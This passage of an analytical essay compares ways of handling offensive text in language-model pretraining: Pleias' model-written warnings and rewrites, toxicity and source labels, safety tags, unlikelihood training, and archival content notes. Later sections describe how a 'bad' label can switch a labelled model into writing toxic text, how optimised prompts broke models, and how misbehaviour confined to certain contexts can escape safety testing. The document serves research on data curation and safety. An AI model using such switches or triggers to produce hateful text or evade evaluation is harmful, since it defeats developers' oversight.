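| Race or origin | 0.734 | 64% | 21% |
| Gender and sexuality | 0.714 | 57% | 11% |
| Religion | 0.729 | 61% | 12% |
| Disability | 0.697 | 64% | 24% |
| Violence | 0.745 | 69% | 4% |

Arnett and colleagues find it reassuring that Celadon's errors are usually small and usually scores that are too low. For violence, most errors are small, but nearly two-thirds are scores that are too high, mainly because Celadon gave a 1 to many passages that Llama had given a 0. For race, a passage that Llama put in the worst category was more likely to get a 0 from Celadon than a 1 or a 2. These figures measure Celadon's agreement with Llama, so they don't show how often either model agrees with a person.

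### Which passages get a warning

The treatment depends mainly on the total of the five scores: 7 or more leads to rewriting, and 4 to 6, or a 3 in one category alone, leads to a warning. Here is how the rule would treat some passages, of which only the exercise column is real:

| Passage | Scores | Total | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial urging readers to lynch Black neighbours | race 3, violence 3 | 6 | Warning |
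| Pamphlet calling for a massacre of Jews | race 3, religion 3, violence 3 | 9 | Rewriting |
| Comic sketch about a deaf immigrant, his wife and their church | race 2, gender 2, religion 2, disability 1 | 7 | Rewriting |
| Newspaper column on exercises that keep women slim | gender 3 | 3 | Warning |
| Notice about the forty Italians | origin 2 | 2 | None |

The lynching editorial gets the maximum score of 3 for both racism and violence, but these add up to only 6, so the rule classes it as mildly toxic and leaves it unchanged. The comic sketch scores below 3 in every category, but Llama rewrites it.

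This doesn't fit the stated aim very well. Arnett and colleagues say warnings are for low levels of toxicity and rewriting is for the most egregious texts, but a total measures how many kinds of offence a text contains as well as how bad they are. Similar hatreds can also get different totals. Incitement against Jews can score for both race and religion, while incitement against Black Americans will usually score only for race. The researchers originally scored race and origin separately and later merged them. With separate scores, an article calling for violence against Chinese immigrants could have reached 9, but after the merger it can reach only 6 unless it also offends in another way.

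The thresholds are lenient because Llama and Celadon may both flag inoffensive text, and every rewritten passage is a loss to the historical record. The thresholds are also easy to change. A developer could rewrite anything that scores 3 in two categories, which would catch the lynching editorial. Someone who expects warnings to work might prefer the existing rule, since the editorial is the kind of text a model should learn to recognise as wrong. The rule is harder to defend if warnings turn out to have little effect, because the model would then train on the editorial much as it would without a warning.

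Celadon's errors can also leave offensive passages without a warning. Suppose Llama would give a passage 3 for race and 0 in every other category. The passage gets a warning only if Celadon also gives it a 3 for race, because a 2 on its own is too low. At the error rate in the first table, 36% of such passages would go into the corpus unmarked, assuming Celadon gives them 0 in the other categories.

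Many of the warnings would be about violence rather than bigotry. In the data used to train Celadon, violence accounts for 58% of the scores of 3. Arnett and colleagues found that every model they tried was most sensitive to violence, and old newspapers are full of reports of murders and accidents.

The strength of the argument from scarcity depends on how much text a filter would remove. The researchers seem to have trained and tested Celadon on every passage with a score above 0 and an equal number of clean ones, about 907,000 in all. That means roughly 450,000 of the 2 million passages, or 23%, had some score above 0. Pleias' *Detoxifying the Commons*, a short summary of the project, puts the share that qualified for rewriting at about 1%. If these shares hold for all of Open Culture, deleting every passage with a score above 0 would remove about 200 billion tokens, while deleting only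 the passages due for rewriting would remove about 9 billion. Scarcity is therefore a strong argument against strict filtering, but it gives little reason to keep the worst 1%. The case for keeping those passages in some form has to rest on their value to the historical record or on what a model can learn from them.

### Why prose instead of a label

Pleias hopes that the warnings will produce a model that can reason about harmful content. A written warning can explain that the lynching editorial incites murder and that the exercise column ties a woman's worth to her figure. A label would mark both with the same symbol, and the model would learn only that somebody disapproved of them. Written warnings also use ordinary words, such as "stereotype", that appear in many other texts, so what the model learns from the warnings is more likely to connect with what it learns elsewhere.

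The position of the warning limits what it can teach, however. For a warning $c$ followed by a passage $d$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(c) - \log p_\theta(d \mid c)$$

The first term is for predicting the warning before the model has seen the passage. The second is for predicting the passage given the warning. To make the second term small, the model still has to give "idle" a high probability after "The Italian is by nature". The proposal presumably relies on the model learning to connect such sentences with a warning and seldom producing them without one.

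The model is not trained to read a bigoted passage and then explain what is wrong with it, which seems closer to reasoning about harmful content. The comment would have to follow the passage for the model to train on $p_\theta(c \mid d)$. Minder and colleagues insert a comment at a random point in the document, which provides some of this training. Arnett and colleagues do not discuss whether the comment should come before or after the passage.

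The instructions for Llama were translated into each language of the corpus, because warnings written only in English would have increased the share of English text and might have led the trained model to associate caution with English. If Llama finds nothing wrong with a passage that Celadon flagged, it explains why, and the explanation stays in the corpus in place of a warning. This is sensible because, if every flagged passage carried a warning, the model might learn to treat anything similar as offensive.

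It is unclear whether Llama is given the categories Celadon has flagged when it writes a warning. Arnett and colleagues stress that they withhold the categories so as not to influence its judgement. But the instructions in their appendix say that the categories will be provided, and Pleias also describes the warnings as based on them. The difference matters because a model given a passage already labelled racist will probably describe it as racist.

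### What a model-written warning looks like

Arnett and colleagues print only two examples of Llama's output for this step. One is for a woman's account of her household finding a newborn child in the yard. The output includes a warning that the discovery "may be upsetting or triggering for some readers". Like a warning on a film, this is meant for a human audience. Llama's instructions were to give legal, ethical, philosophical or cultural arguments, and the warning contains none. The human annotators had given the passage a total of 1, so under the thresholds it would not have had a warning.

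The other example is an Italian fable about an old man who throws stones at a boy to drive him out of his apple tree. Llama's answer was that the fable contains nothing discriminatory or violent. That is reasonable for a fable, though a strict reader might count the stone-throwing as violence. The answer is printed in English, which the translated instructions were meant to prevent, but the researchers may have translated it for publication.

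Neither passage is bigoted, so the examples don't show how Llama would explain what is wrong with a racist editorial. The best available evidence comes from ToxicCommons, where Llama had to give reasons for its scores. Some of those reasons are good. In scoring a text that calls women "dependent queens" who long for a king, for example, it criticized the author for presenting a social arrangement as a law of nature.

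Others show that Llama misread the text. In one passage, the author demands that the state free women from Catholic convents and warns readers never to trust a priest. Llama treated the convent as a prison and criticised the author's assumptions about why women want to leave prison. In another, the author complains that the federal government gives 1,977 of the best posts to northerners and 173 to southerners. Llama correctly identified the author's resentment of Black officeholders, but it also described this defender of the South as prejudiced against southerners.

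The same model writes the warnings, so mistakes like these would carry over into them. A modern reader who knows little about the 19th century might make similar mistakes, but a historian would make fewer. A wrong explanation in front of a passage could teach a model trained on the text something false about both the period and the offence. Arnett and colleagues say that they could not afford to have people check all the annotations. They also see an advantage in using a model, because it spares people from reading large amounts of hateful text.

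### What rewriting does to an article

Llama rewrites the texts with the highest totals. It has to remove the offensive material, keep the style, tone and content as close to the original as possible, and list its changes. Arnett and colleagues print two results, both from newspaper articles about race in the American South. These show what the method does, although neither article qualifies for rewriting by the human scores. One has a total of 3, which is enough for a warning, and the other has a total of 2.

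The first article is about Langston, a Black politician who was contesting a seat in Congress. The author remarks, using a slur, that the administration is good at disposing of Black politicians in a way that pleases white Republicans. In Llama's version, the administration is good at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders", which removes the slur but also turns an accusation of betrayal into praise. Llama also changed the claim that opponents "stole votes" to say they "mishandled votes", although its instructions were to leave non-toxic text alone.

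The second article attacks white southerners who refuse manual work and live off the labour of their Black neighbours. Llama replaced "whites" with "wealthy landowners" and "blacks" with "laborers", which removed race from the article. The new version doesn't make sense, because the wealthy landowners still refuse to work "no matter if poverty stares them in the face". The original uses offensive words, but it criticises the racial order, and a model trained on the rewritten version would learn nothing from it about that order.

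Arnett and colleagues found that when a text has no content apart from the offence, Llama rewrites all of it as an argument against the original position. A racist tract then enters the corpus as an anti-racist one in period style. Only about 1% of the data qualifies for rewriting, which limits the damage, but that 1% includes some of the most important evidence of what people in the past were willing to print.

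### What became of the warnings

Arnett and colleagues tested only the Celadon part of the pipeline and did not train a language model on the treated text. Pleias wrote that it hoped to provide evidence in future work that the procedure reduces harmful behaviour. The proposal is detailed and its rationale is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

It is also doubtful whether the warnings ever reached the published corpus. *Detoxifying the Commons* describes them as already added to Pleias' data. But in its later announcement of Common Corpus, *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (November 2024), Pleias says that its system finds and removes harmful language about minorities. On the download page, *Common Corpus*, the company says it removed texts with high toxicity scores and texts that contain slurs or other offensive terms.

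This departs from the plan, which was to rewrite the highest-scoring texts and to base the scores on more than individual words. Arnett and colleagues had themselves warned against filtering by word.

Other accounts mention rewriting but not warnings. AI Alliance's *Pleias Releases Common Corpus, The Largest Open Multilingual Dataset for LLM training* describes removing or rewriting extremely harmful content, and a team account published by Mozilla describes the same two treatments. So do Langlais and colleagues, who include Arnett and her earlier co-authors, in their section on toxicity. Describing one of its own models, Pleias says it used rewriting for "mildly problematic passages", the ones that were meant to get warnings. The simplest explanation is that Pleias dropped the warnings in favour of removal and rewriting, though short descriptions can leave things out.

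The company trained the Pleias 1.0 family of models on the corpus and released it in December 2024, with base models of 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters. Langlais and colleagues state that these were trained on Common Corpus alone. According to the release announcement, quoted in Thought Shrapnel (2024), the models are safe and had "the lowest results on the toxicity benchmark".

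Even if that claim is true, it is very weak evidence about warnings. Pleias deliberately excluded Common Crawl from its training data, so its models were trained on far less of the ordinary web than most others. The company also removed offensive text from the corpus before training them. Either choice could explain a low toxicity score. To find out what warnings do, someone would have to train the same model twice on the same historical passages, once with the warnings and once without, and compare how often each version repeats the prejudices and how well it explains them.

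## Keeping offensive text under a machine-readable label

Conditional training keeps offensive text in the corpus but labels the training text, for example as "good" or "bad", so that the developer can later ask the model for only "good" text. Adding a label takes much less compute than adding a written warning because no language model has to write it. Researchers have trained the same model with and without labels and compared the results.

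### How conditional training works

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining, filtering and three other methods. They labelled individual sentences. For a document with sentences $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the ordinary pretraining loss is

$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

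Filtering uses the same loss but skips every document whose average toxicity score is above a threshold $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{filter}} = \begin{cases} L_{\text{plain}} & \text{if the average score is at most } \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Conditional training puts a label $c_i$ before each sentence. If $h_i$ stands for all the earlier sentences and their labels, the loss is

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ \log p_\theta(c_i \mid h_i) + \log p_\theta(x_i \mid h_i, c_i) \big]$$

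The first term is for predicting the label, or whether the next sentence will be offensive, from the text so far. The second is for predicting the sentence given the label. As with a written warning, the model still learns that "idle" follows "The Italian is by nature", but it learns this as text that comes after the label "bad".

In the notice about the forty Italians, the sentence about the train would be labelled "good", and the sentence about the Italian character would be labelled "bad" if the classifier caught it. A filter would either delete both sentences or keep both.

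Korbak and colleagues found that labeling individual sentences worked much better than labeling whole documents. One likely reason is that, with sentence labels, a "good" sentence sometimes follows a "bad" one, so the model trains on examples of offensive text continued inoffensively. With one label per document, documents labeled "good" would rarely open with offensive text.

The researchers left about one sentence in a hundred unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability. For the toxicity tests, they put a single "good" label at the start and set the probability of both labels to zero from then on, so the model could not produce a "bad" label partway through.

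### What labels can gain over filtering

Suppose that a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 20 are toxic. The classifier flags 18 of the toxic documents and, by mistake, 10 clean ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, each document gets one label:

| | Labelled "bad" | Labelled "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

A model that reproduced the proportions of its corpus exactly would write something toxic 2% of the time without a label. It would do so about 0.2% of the time (2 in 972) after the label "good" and 64% of the time (18 in 28) after "bad".

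Filtering with the same classifier would delete the 28 flagged documents and keep the other 972. A model that imitated the filtered corpus perfectly would produce toxic text 2 times in 972, the same rate as the labelled model when given the label "good".

The same is true for any classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a document $d$ after "good" is

$$p(d \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(d)\, p(\text{good} \mid d)}{p(\text{good})}$$

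For a flagged document, $p(\text{good} \mid d)$ is 0, so the document drops out. For every other document it is 1, so their probabilities all rise by the same factor, here 1,000/972, which gives the filtered corpus. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) applies the same reasoning to alignment in general, using the pretrained model as $p(d)$ and human preferences as the evidence for updating it.

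Labels can therefore work better than filtering only if a real model learns something useful from the 28 flagged documents, such as facts, vocabulary or a better sense of what makes a text offensive. A real model uses the same parameters under both labels, so what it learns from text labelled "bad" can improve what it writes under "good". The shared parameters can also carry some of the offensive style into that writing.

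In this example the flagged documents are only 2.8% of the corpus, so labeling them instead of removing them retains little extra data. Labeling retains more when the threshold is strict. The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried removed 78% of the documents, and a developer who labeled those documents instead could train on all of them.

Both methods depend on the classifier's accuracy. If it had caught only 10 of the 20 toxic documents, the ideal imitator would write toxic text about 1% of the time after "good" (10 in 980), and so would the filtered model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering became substantially worse when researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random. The same errors should also make labelling less effective.

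The 10 clean documents that the classifier flagged by mistake stay in training, which is an advantage over filtering. But a model that imitated its training data perfectly would never reproduce them after the label "good". If a classifier mistakes African American English for abuse, a model trained with labels could learn to read the dialect but avoid writing it.

### Labels against filtering in a small model

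Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The models are tiny by current standards; Reflection's Beam has about 4,000 times as many parameters.

Detoxify, an open classifier, scored every sentence for toxicity. The appendix gives the threshold as 0.00056, presumably the highest score at which a sentence was still labelled "good". If so, the "bad" label covered many sentences that few readers would call toxic.

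Each model then wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt. Their mean toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a fall of 92%. Filtering also did well, coming second. The same classifier, Detoxify, assigned the labels and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding text that Detoxify scores as toxic, whether or not it is.

Labels also harmed the model's general ability less than filtering did on most measures. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the labelled model did slightly better than the plain one, while the filtered model did worse. After extra training on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the plain model averaged 72.1, the labelled one 71.4 and the filtered one 71.0. Scores varied by 0.5 to 0.7 between repeated runs, so the 0.4-point difference between labels and filtering could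 easily be chance. Filtering did better than labels on one code-writing test, in an experiment where the labels marked poorly formatted code.

The results are less reassuring when someone tries to provoke the model. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts likely to draw offensive replies and improve them over ten rounds. The most effective prompt they list drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the plain model and 0.16 from the labelled one. The labelled model was much more robust, but its average toxicity was still rising after ten rounds.

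They also tested adding labels late, to models that had already trained without them on half or nine-tenths of the text. Both models ended up more toxic than the one trained with labels throughout, and the one that got labels later was the more toxic of the two. Even the shorter labeled phase used a tenth of all the training text, a much larger share than post-training usually gets.

### Numbers and sentences as labels

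In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues tested labels on larger models at NVIDIA. They split a corpus of 339 billion tokens into 2,000-token samples and scored each with Perspective.

One kind of label, called MEDA, looks like a raw score. Samples that scored below 0.1 got "toxicity: 0.1", and samples that scored 0.5 or more got "toxicity: 0.5". The other kind, INST, is a descriptive sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Samples that scored between those thresholds got neither kind of label. An INST label uses ordinary words but doesn't explain anything about the particular text, so it is more like a symbol than the warnings that Arnett and colleagues proposed.

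The main experiments used models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. On RealToxicityPrompts, with the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, MEDA cut the chance of a toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 54% on average and INST by 61%. Filtering out the samples that scored above 0.5, and replacing them with non-toxic ones, cut it by 17%. The table shows the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter models with the most training, and for a later test with 8.3 billion parameters:

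| Parameters | Treatment of the corpus | No label before the prompt | Non-toxic label before the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | None | 37% | |
| 1.3 billion | Filtering | 31% | |
| 1.3 billion | MEDA | 34% | 16% |
| 1.3 billion | INST | 34% | 14% |
| 8.3 billion | None | 35% | |
| 8.3 billion | Filtering | 28% | |
| 8.3 billion | INST | 30% | 11% |

Labelling seems to work much better than filtering here, although a model that imitated its training data perfectly would do equally well with either. Much of the difference probably comes from the thresholds. The filter removed only samples scoring above 0.5 for toxicity, about 4% of the corpus, while the non-toxic label appeared only on samples below 0.1. Asking the model for non-toxic text therefore meant asking for text like the cleanest third of the corpus. A fair comparison would use a filter that kept only that third.

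Prabhumoye and colleagues did not try such a strict filter, because they would have struggled to replace the lost text, but they lowered the filter's threshold for one of the smallest models. The filter cut the chance of a toxic continuation by 18.5% at a threshold of 0.5, 31% at 0.4 and 37% at 0.35, while INST cut it by 59%. The gap narrowed as the threshold fell, and it might have closed entirely at 0.1. Even so, the result is a good argument for labels, because they gave a model trained on the whole corpus the effect of a very strict filter.

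The results are less encouraging when the prompt has no label. Nine-tenths of the toxic samples had a toxic label, so the unlabelled part of the corpus was almost free of toxic text (about 0.6% of samples in the INST corpus). Without a label, a model that imitated its training data perfectly would write like that part and do nearly as well as the filtered model. But the INST models cut the chance of toxic text by only about 8% on average, roughly half as much as filtering did. Some of what they learned under the toxic label evidently carried over to their unlabelled writing. At 8.3 billion parameters the cut was 13%, against 20% for filtering, so this effect may shrink as models grow, though one larger model is weak evidence.

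Supporters of labels also hope that a model trained on offensive text marked as such will be better at recognising it. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this by showing each model 32 examples and asking whether further texts were offensive, insulting or lewd, or aimed at a group. On their measure, guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters scored between 49.5 and 57.2, so they could barely do the task and the differences between them mean little. With 8.3 billion parameters, the plain model scored 54.7 and the INST model, trained with labels, scored 61.7, but the filtered model, trained with toxic samples replaced by clean ones, did almost as well at 61.0.

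Google used toxicity labels in PaLM 2, a commercial model from 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that the model achieved good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data. Labelling only a fraction saves money that a developer could spend on a slower, more accurate classifier. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) says that Google's technical report mentions using Perspective scores in training. The paper compared PaLM 2's own safety ratings with Perspective's on a sample of 12,700 texts and found that they correlated. It suggests that PaLM 2's ratings may be poorly calibrated because Perspective's are.

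### Labels that name the source

A developer can do without a toxicity classifier by labelling each document with the website it came from. The idea goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 model that was trained on documents marked with codes for their source and could then write in the style of a chosen source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues applied it to models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). Their method, MeCo, puts the site's address before every document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%.

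The unlabelled final stage is important because a model that had addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3 on ten standard tests when given none, compared with 55.7 for a plain model. With the final stage, the average was 56.7, as good as a plain model trained on 50% more text (240 billion tokens instead of 160 billion). Gao and colleagues could run each experiment only once, but the improvement appeared at every model size and with three different corpora.

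Source labels also changed how toxic the models' writing was. Gao and colleagues repeated Korbak and colleagues' test, with 4,096 short texts scored by Detoxify. Putting Wikipedia's address in front reduced the toxicity of a MeCo model several-fold compared with a plain model that had no address. It also helped the plain model, though less, presumably because web addresses are common in ordinary text. But an address doesn't distinguish offensive text from other text in the same source, so the notice about the Italians would have the same newspaper archive address as the grain prices on the same page.

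The symbols do not need to mean anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score on the ten tests was still 56.7. They conclude that the benefit comes from showing the model which documents belong together. The labels "good" and "bad" are therefore probably a convenience for the developer, and two arbitrary symbols would work as well.

Later studies disagree about which labels speed up learning. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses needed 40% less text to match one trained without labels, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports the same speed-up from fine-grained quality scores but no noticeable change from coarse labels. A label with only two values, "good" and "bad", is as coarse as possible, so it probably won't make a model learn faster.

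Finer labels may control toxicity less well, though. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced their two values with exact Perspective scores, such as 0.01 or 0.67, the chance of toxic text fell by only 7%. Perhaps each exact score was too rare for the model to learn what it meant.

Labels may also make a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a few words, because a model that always has a label gets less practice at it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes tests on artificial languages in which labels helped with long prompts but not with short ones. If this carries over to real text, a model trained with toxicity labels might be slow to detect that a conversation is turning hostile. Korbak and colleagues' loss might guard against this, because it also trains the model to predict the label, but Gao and colleagues left out the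 label-prediction term after finding that it slightly hurt performance.

### Labels inside the offensive text

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points inside harmful documents, at about 5% of the token positions, and never in safe ones. Unlike a label at the start of a document, this placement trained the models directly to recognise harmful text, because they had to predict the tag from the offensive words before it.

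The program also uses the model's predictions of the tag to filter its output for harmful text as it writes. The program keeps ten possible continuations at once. At each step, it checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next and discards the half of the candidates for which the tag is most likely.

Sam and colleagues introduced harmful text and its tags at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. With the tag-based filter on, the models that had tags from the start complied with the fewest harmful requests. This was still true after post-training and after further training on mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's safety training. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time when the tag was present from pretraining and about 30% when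 it was introduced only later.

Introducing tags early had drawbacks. Models that got their tags after 20% or 60% of training held up significantly better against attacks that added strings of characters optimised to break them. Early tags also made the filtered model refuse slightly more harmless requests, though the answers it did give were more often helpful.

These experiments can't isolate the tag's effect, because the models with tags also trained on rewritten versions of harmful pages and on examples of refusals. The best evidence for the tag itself comes from a simple classifier that Sam and colleagues trained to tell safe text from harmful text using a model's internal activity. An early start made this only slightly easier in models without tags, but much easier in models with them. The tests also covered harmful requests in general, and a model that refuses to help with fraud could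 still write the notice about the Italians.

### A switch that turns both ways

In the worked example, the ideal imitator wrote toxic text 64% of the time after "bad", 32 times as often as with no label. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can use their model to produce toxic text by putting the toxic label before a prompt. They ran prompts only with the non-toxic label, so they do not report how toxic the result would be.

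A company that runs the model on its own computers can prevent users from using the label by deleting its special symbol from whatever they type. This is harder when the label is a web address or a sentence in ordinary words, such as "This is a toxic post," because anyone can type those. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads the weights controls the labels too.

The extra danger is probably modest. People can already get offensive text from a plain base model by prompting it with some, as Welbl and colleagues did. The switch makes this a little easier and more reliable. It also has legitimate uses, such as generating examples to train a classifier or letting users choose what they see.

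A label used to switch a model's tone can have other effects. Gao and colleagues put the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, in front of general-knowledge questions. Accuracy on a common-sense test was 53.6%, compared with 60.9% after the address of a trivia site. The model had learned that the two sites differ in reliability as well as rudeness. A model could likewise associate a "bad" label with whatever else is typical of flagged text, including the dialects and subjects that classifiers flag by mistake.

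The switch also complicates safety testing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes small fine-tuning experiments in which common remedies for bad behaviour did not remove it but confined it to particular contexts. A "bad" label is designed to be such a context. A developer who tests a labelled model only under the "good" label would learn little about how it behaves when the label is missing, or when a user finds a phrase that has the same effect as the "bad" label.

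Developers who don't want a switch can keep the offensive text and penalise the model for predicting it. In Korbak and colleagues' version, called unlikelihood training, the loss for a "bad" sentence falls as the model gives its words less probability. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a more selective method that first finds the individual tokens responsible for toxicity. For a document whose toxic tokens are at the positions in $T$, the loss is

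$$L = -\sum_{t \notin T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) + \lambda \sum_{t \in T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The plus sign reverses the usual lesson, so the model is rewarded for finding "idle" unlikely after "The Italian is by nature".

Unlikelihood training made Korbak and colleagues' model more resistant to hostile prompts than labels did. But its GLUE average fell to 68.8, and it was very bad at guessing the last word of a passage. A model trained this way would also be little use to a historian who wanted the notice in its original words, whereas a labelled model might still produce it when given the "bad" label.

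## Letting users choose what they are exposed to

Opt-in arrangements let users see offensive material they need without showing it to everyone else. A historian who asks for the original wording of the notice about the forty Italians has a good reason to read it. A novelist writing a bigoted character or an engineer collecting examples for a toxicity classifier might need similar material.

The main argument for opt-in is that users should be able to decide for themselves what they are exposed to. A text such as a newspaper notice can count as toxic under one published threshold and not under another, and none of these thresholds is obviously right. A developer who deletes everything above its own threshold decides for everyone who later uses the corpus or the model, including adults who could read the same newspaper in a public library. With opt-in, the developer still has to choose a default,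 but users can change it.

### Content notes in libraries and archives

Archives hold a lot of offensive material, and many now show a *content note* before it, a short text that helps people decide whether to go on. Historic England's *How Do I Frame Dated or Offensive Historic Language and Content* gives the example of "lunatic", once a legal term for people with mental illnesses, which survives in many old records and on buildings. People writing about the subject today should use modern words, but when they quote the records they can keep the old term and explain in a note why it is there. The guide recommends giving readers enough detail to decide. It says a blanket note for a whole online archive is acceptable, but a note on each item is better.

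Historic England's archive is reviewing the language of more than 2.3 million catalogue records. It replaces or explains offensive terms in the catalogue but has decided not to remove or suppress the historical material itself.

American librarians have long objected to warning labels. *Content Warnings and Censorship* (Antelman, 2023) describes a 1951 dispute in which the New Jersey chapter of the Sons of the American Revolution wanted libraries to label books that favoured communism. The American Library Association passed a resolution against labelling. Its 2015 guidance allows *viewpoint-neutral* labels, which help people find things. It opposes *prejudicial* labels, which try to shape readers' attitudes to a work or discourage them from using it, and calls such labelling "a censor's tool".

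Content notes spread quickly in American archives after Temple University's library wrote an influential one in 2018. Since 2021 the US National Archives has shown a banner about potentially harmful content across its whole catalogue. Antelman, a librarian at the University of California, Santa Barbara, objects that someone who looks up the Declaration of Independence sees the banner too and may wonder what is wrong with the document. Antelman also argues that a warning about racist language reduces a complex work to one of its features and is condescending to adults, who can judge a text for themselves.

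She objects more to the word "harmful" than to "potentially offensive". A library that calls an item potentially offensive leaves the judgement to the reader, but one that calls it harmful has already conceded the main point to anyone who later demands its withdrawal. Automatic flagging can also define harm very broadly. A Duke University project that audited archival descriptions for harmful language included words such as "acclaimed" and "eminent", which it classed as aggrandizement.

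Supporters of content notes can reply that a note leaves the material in place. Readers who don't want to see it can stop, and the rest lose very little. Antelman illustrates the danger of withdrawal mainly with an imagined case, and one of her real examples suggests the opposite. Hollins University temporarily removed some material from its digital library after a scandal over old yearbooks. It then used a note to explain why the collection may offend, say that it does not reflect the university's values, and defend keeping the historical record. Antelman calls this a model of balance, and the note may well have made it easier to keep the collection open.

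She also accepts statements that explain when and how a text was written, and objects mainly to institutions passing judgment on it. ALA guidance revised in 2019 recommends giving context instead of removing offensive works.

By that standard, many of the labels that AI developers use are prejudicial. A toxicity score or the label "bad" gives a verdict without reasons. A label such as "newspaper, 1890s, ethnic stereotype" is closer to viewpoint-neutral, though someone still has to decide what counts as a stereotype. Unlike a content note, an opt-in requirement can also restrict access. The ALA considers it censorship to restrict access to a work out of disapproval of its content. Requiring researchers to apply for access to a toxic subset would fit that description fairly well.

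### Whether warnings help the people who see them

People often defend warnings as a way to protect readers from distress. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023) by combining the results of 12 studies. In most of these, researchers gave a warning to randomly chosen participants and then showed everyone something distressing.

The effect sizes below are from the 2022 preprint, as given in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. The numbers of studies are from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, which summarizes the published version. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the warned and unwarned groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

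| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning ($d$) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made almost no difference to how upset people were by the material, but made them more anxious before they saw it. If anxiety follows a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.43 means the average person who had seen a warning was more anxious than about two-thirds of those who hadn't. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

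Warnings had close to zero effect on avoidance, though a small effect in either direction is possible. Bridgland and colleagues call the findings mixed, because warnings either have no effect on whether people look or, in some circumstances, make them more likely to look.

In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, however, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to avoid it.

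Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports a later study of warnings in everyday life by Bridgland and two other colleagues. The researchers asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary for a week, noting the warnings they came across and whether they went on to view the content. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the content anyway, giving curiosity as the reason. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid the content.

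These results may not apply directly to archives or chatbots. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a commentary by suicide-prevention researchers, points out that the 12 studies mostly covered adults in Western countries and measured immediate reactions. The meta-analysis also included only warnings that the material might stir up memories or emotions from people's own past. It left out general warnings like film ratings, and a note that a newspaper contains the racial language of the 1890s is also different from the warnings it studied.

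Still, the findings are evidence against relying on warnings to calm readers or keep them away. They weaken the case for opt-in less, because someone who reads a warning, gets curious and carries on has still made a choice. A minority may also use warnings to avoid material without moving the average effect far from zero, particularly if the same warnings attract other people. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, participants said that blurred images and warnings let them choose, and one reported scrolling past. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Bridgland still uses warnings in her classes but tells students that the warnings won't change how the material makes them feel.

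A warning meant to inform a choice should describe the material. Bridgland suggests that vague warnings, sometimes just the letters "TW", make people look because they want to know what they are missing. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) tested short descriptions on the screens that social media platforms place over images. Most participants uncovered the image, and the descriptions did not add to their distress. A description probably won't make the material easier to bear, though. Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* reports that specific and vague warnings had similar results.

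### Choosing part of a corpus

People can choose what a language model exposes them to at three points: when they select the training text, when they get access to a finished model, and when they read its output.

A publisher of training text can give every document a toxicity score and let whoever trains on the corpus choose the threshold. The Hindi and Portuguese corpora with separate toxic subsets offer a simple version of this, with one dividing line, but individual scores would allow finer choices. A company making a homework helper could drop every document scoring above 0.1, while a team building a historical model could keep the whole corpus.

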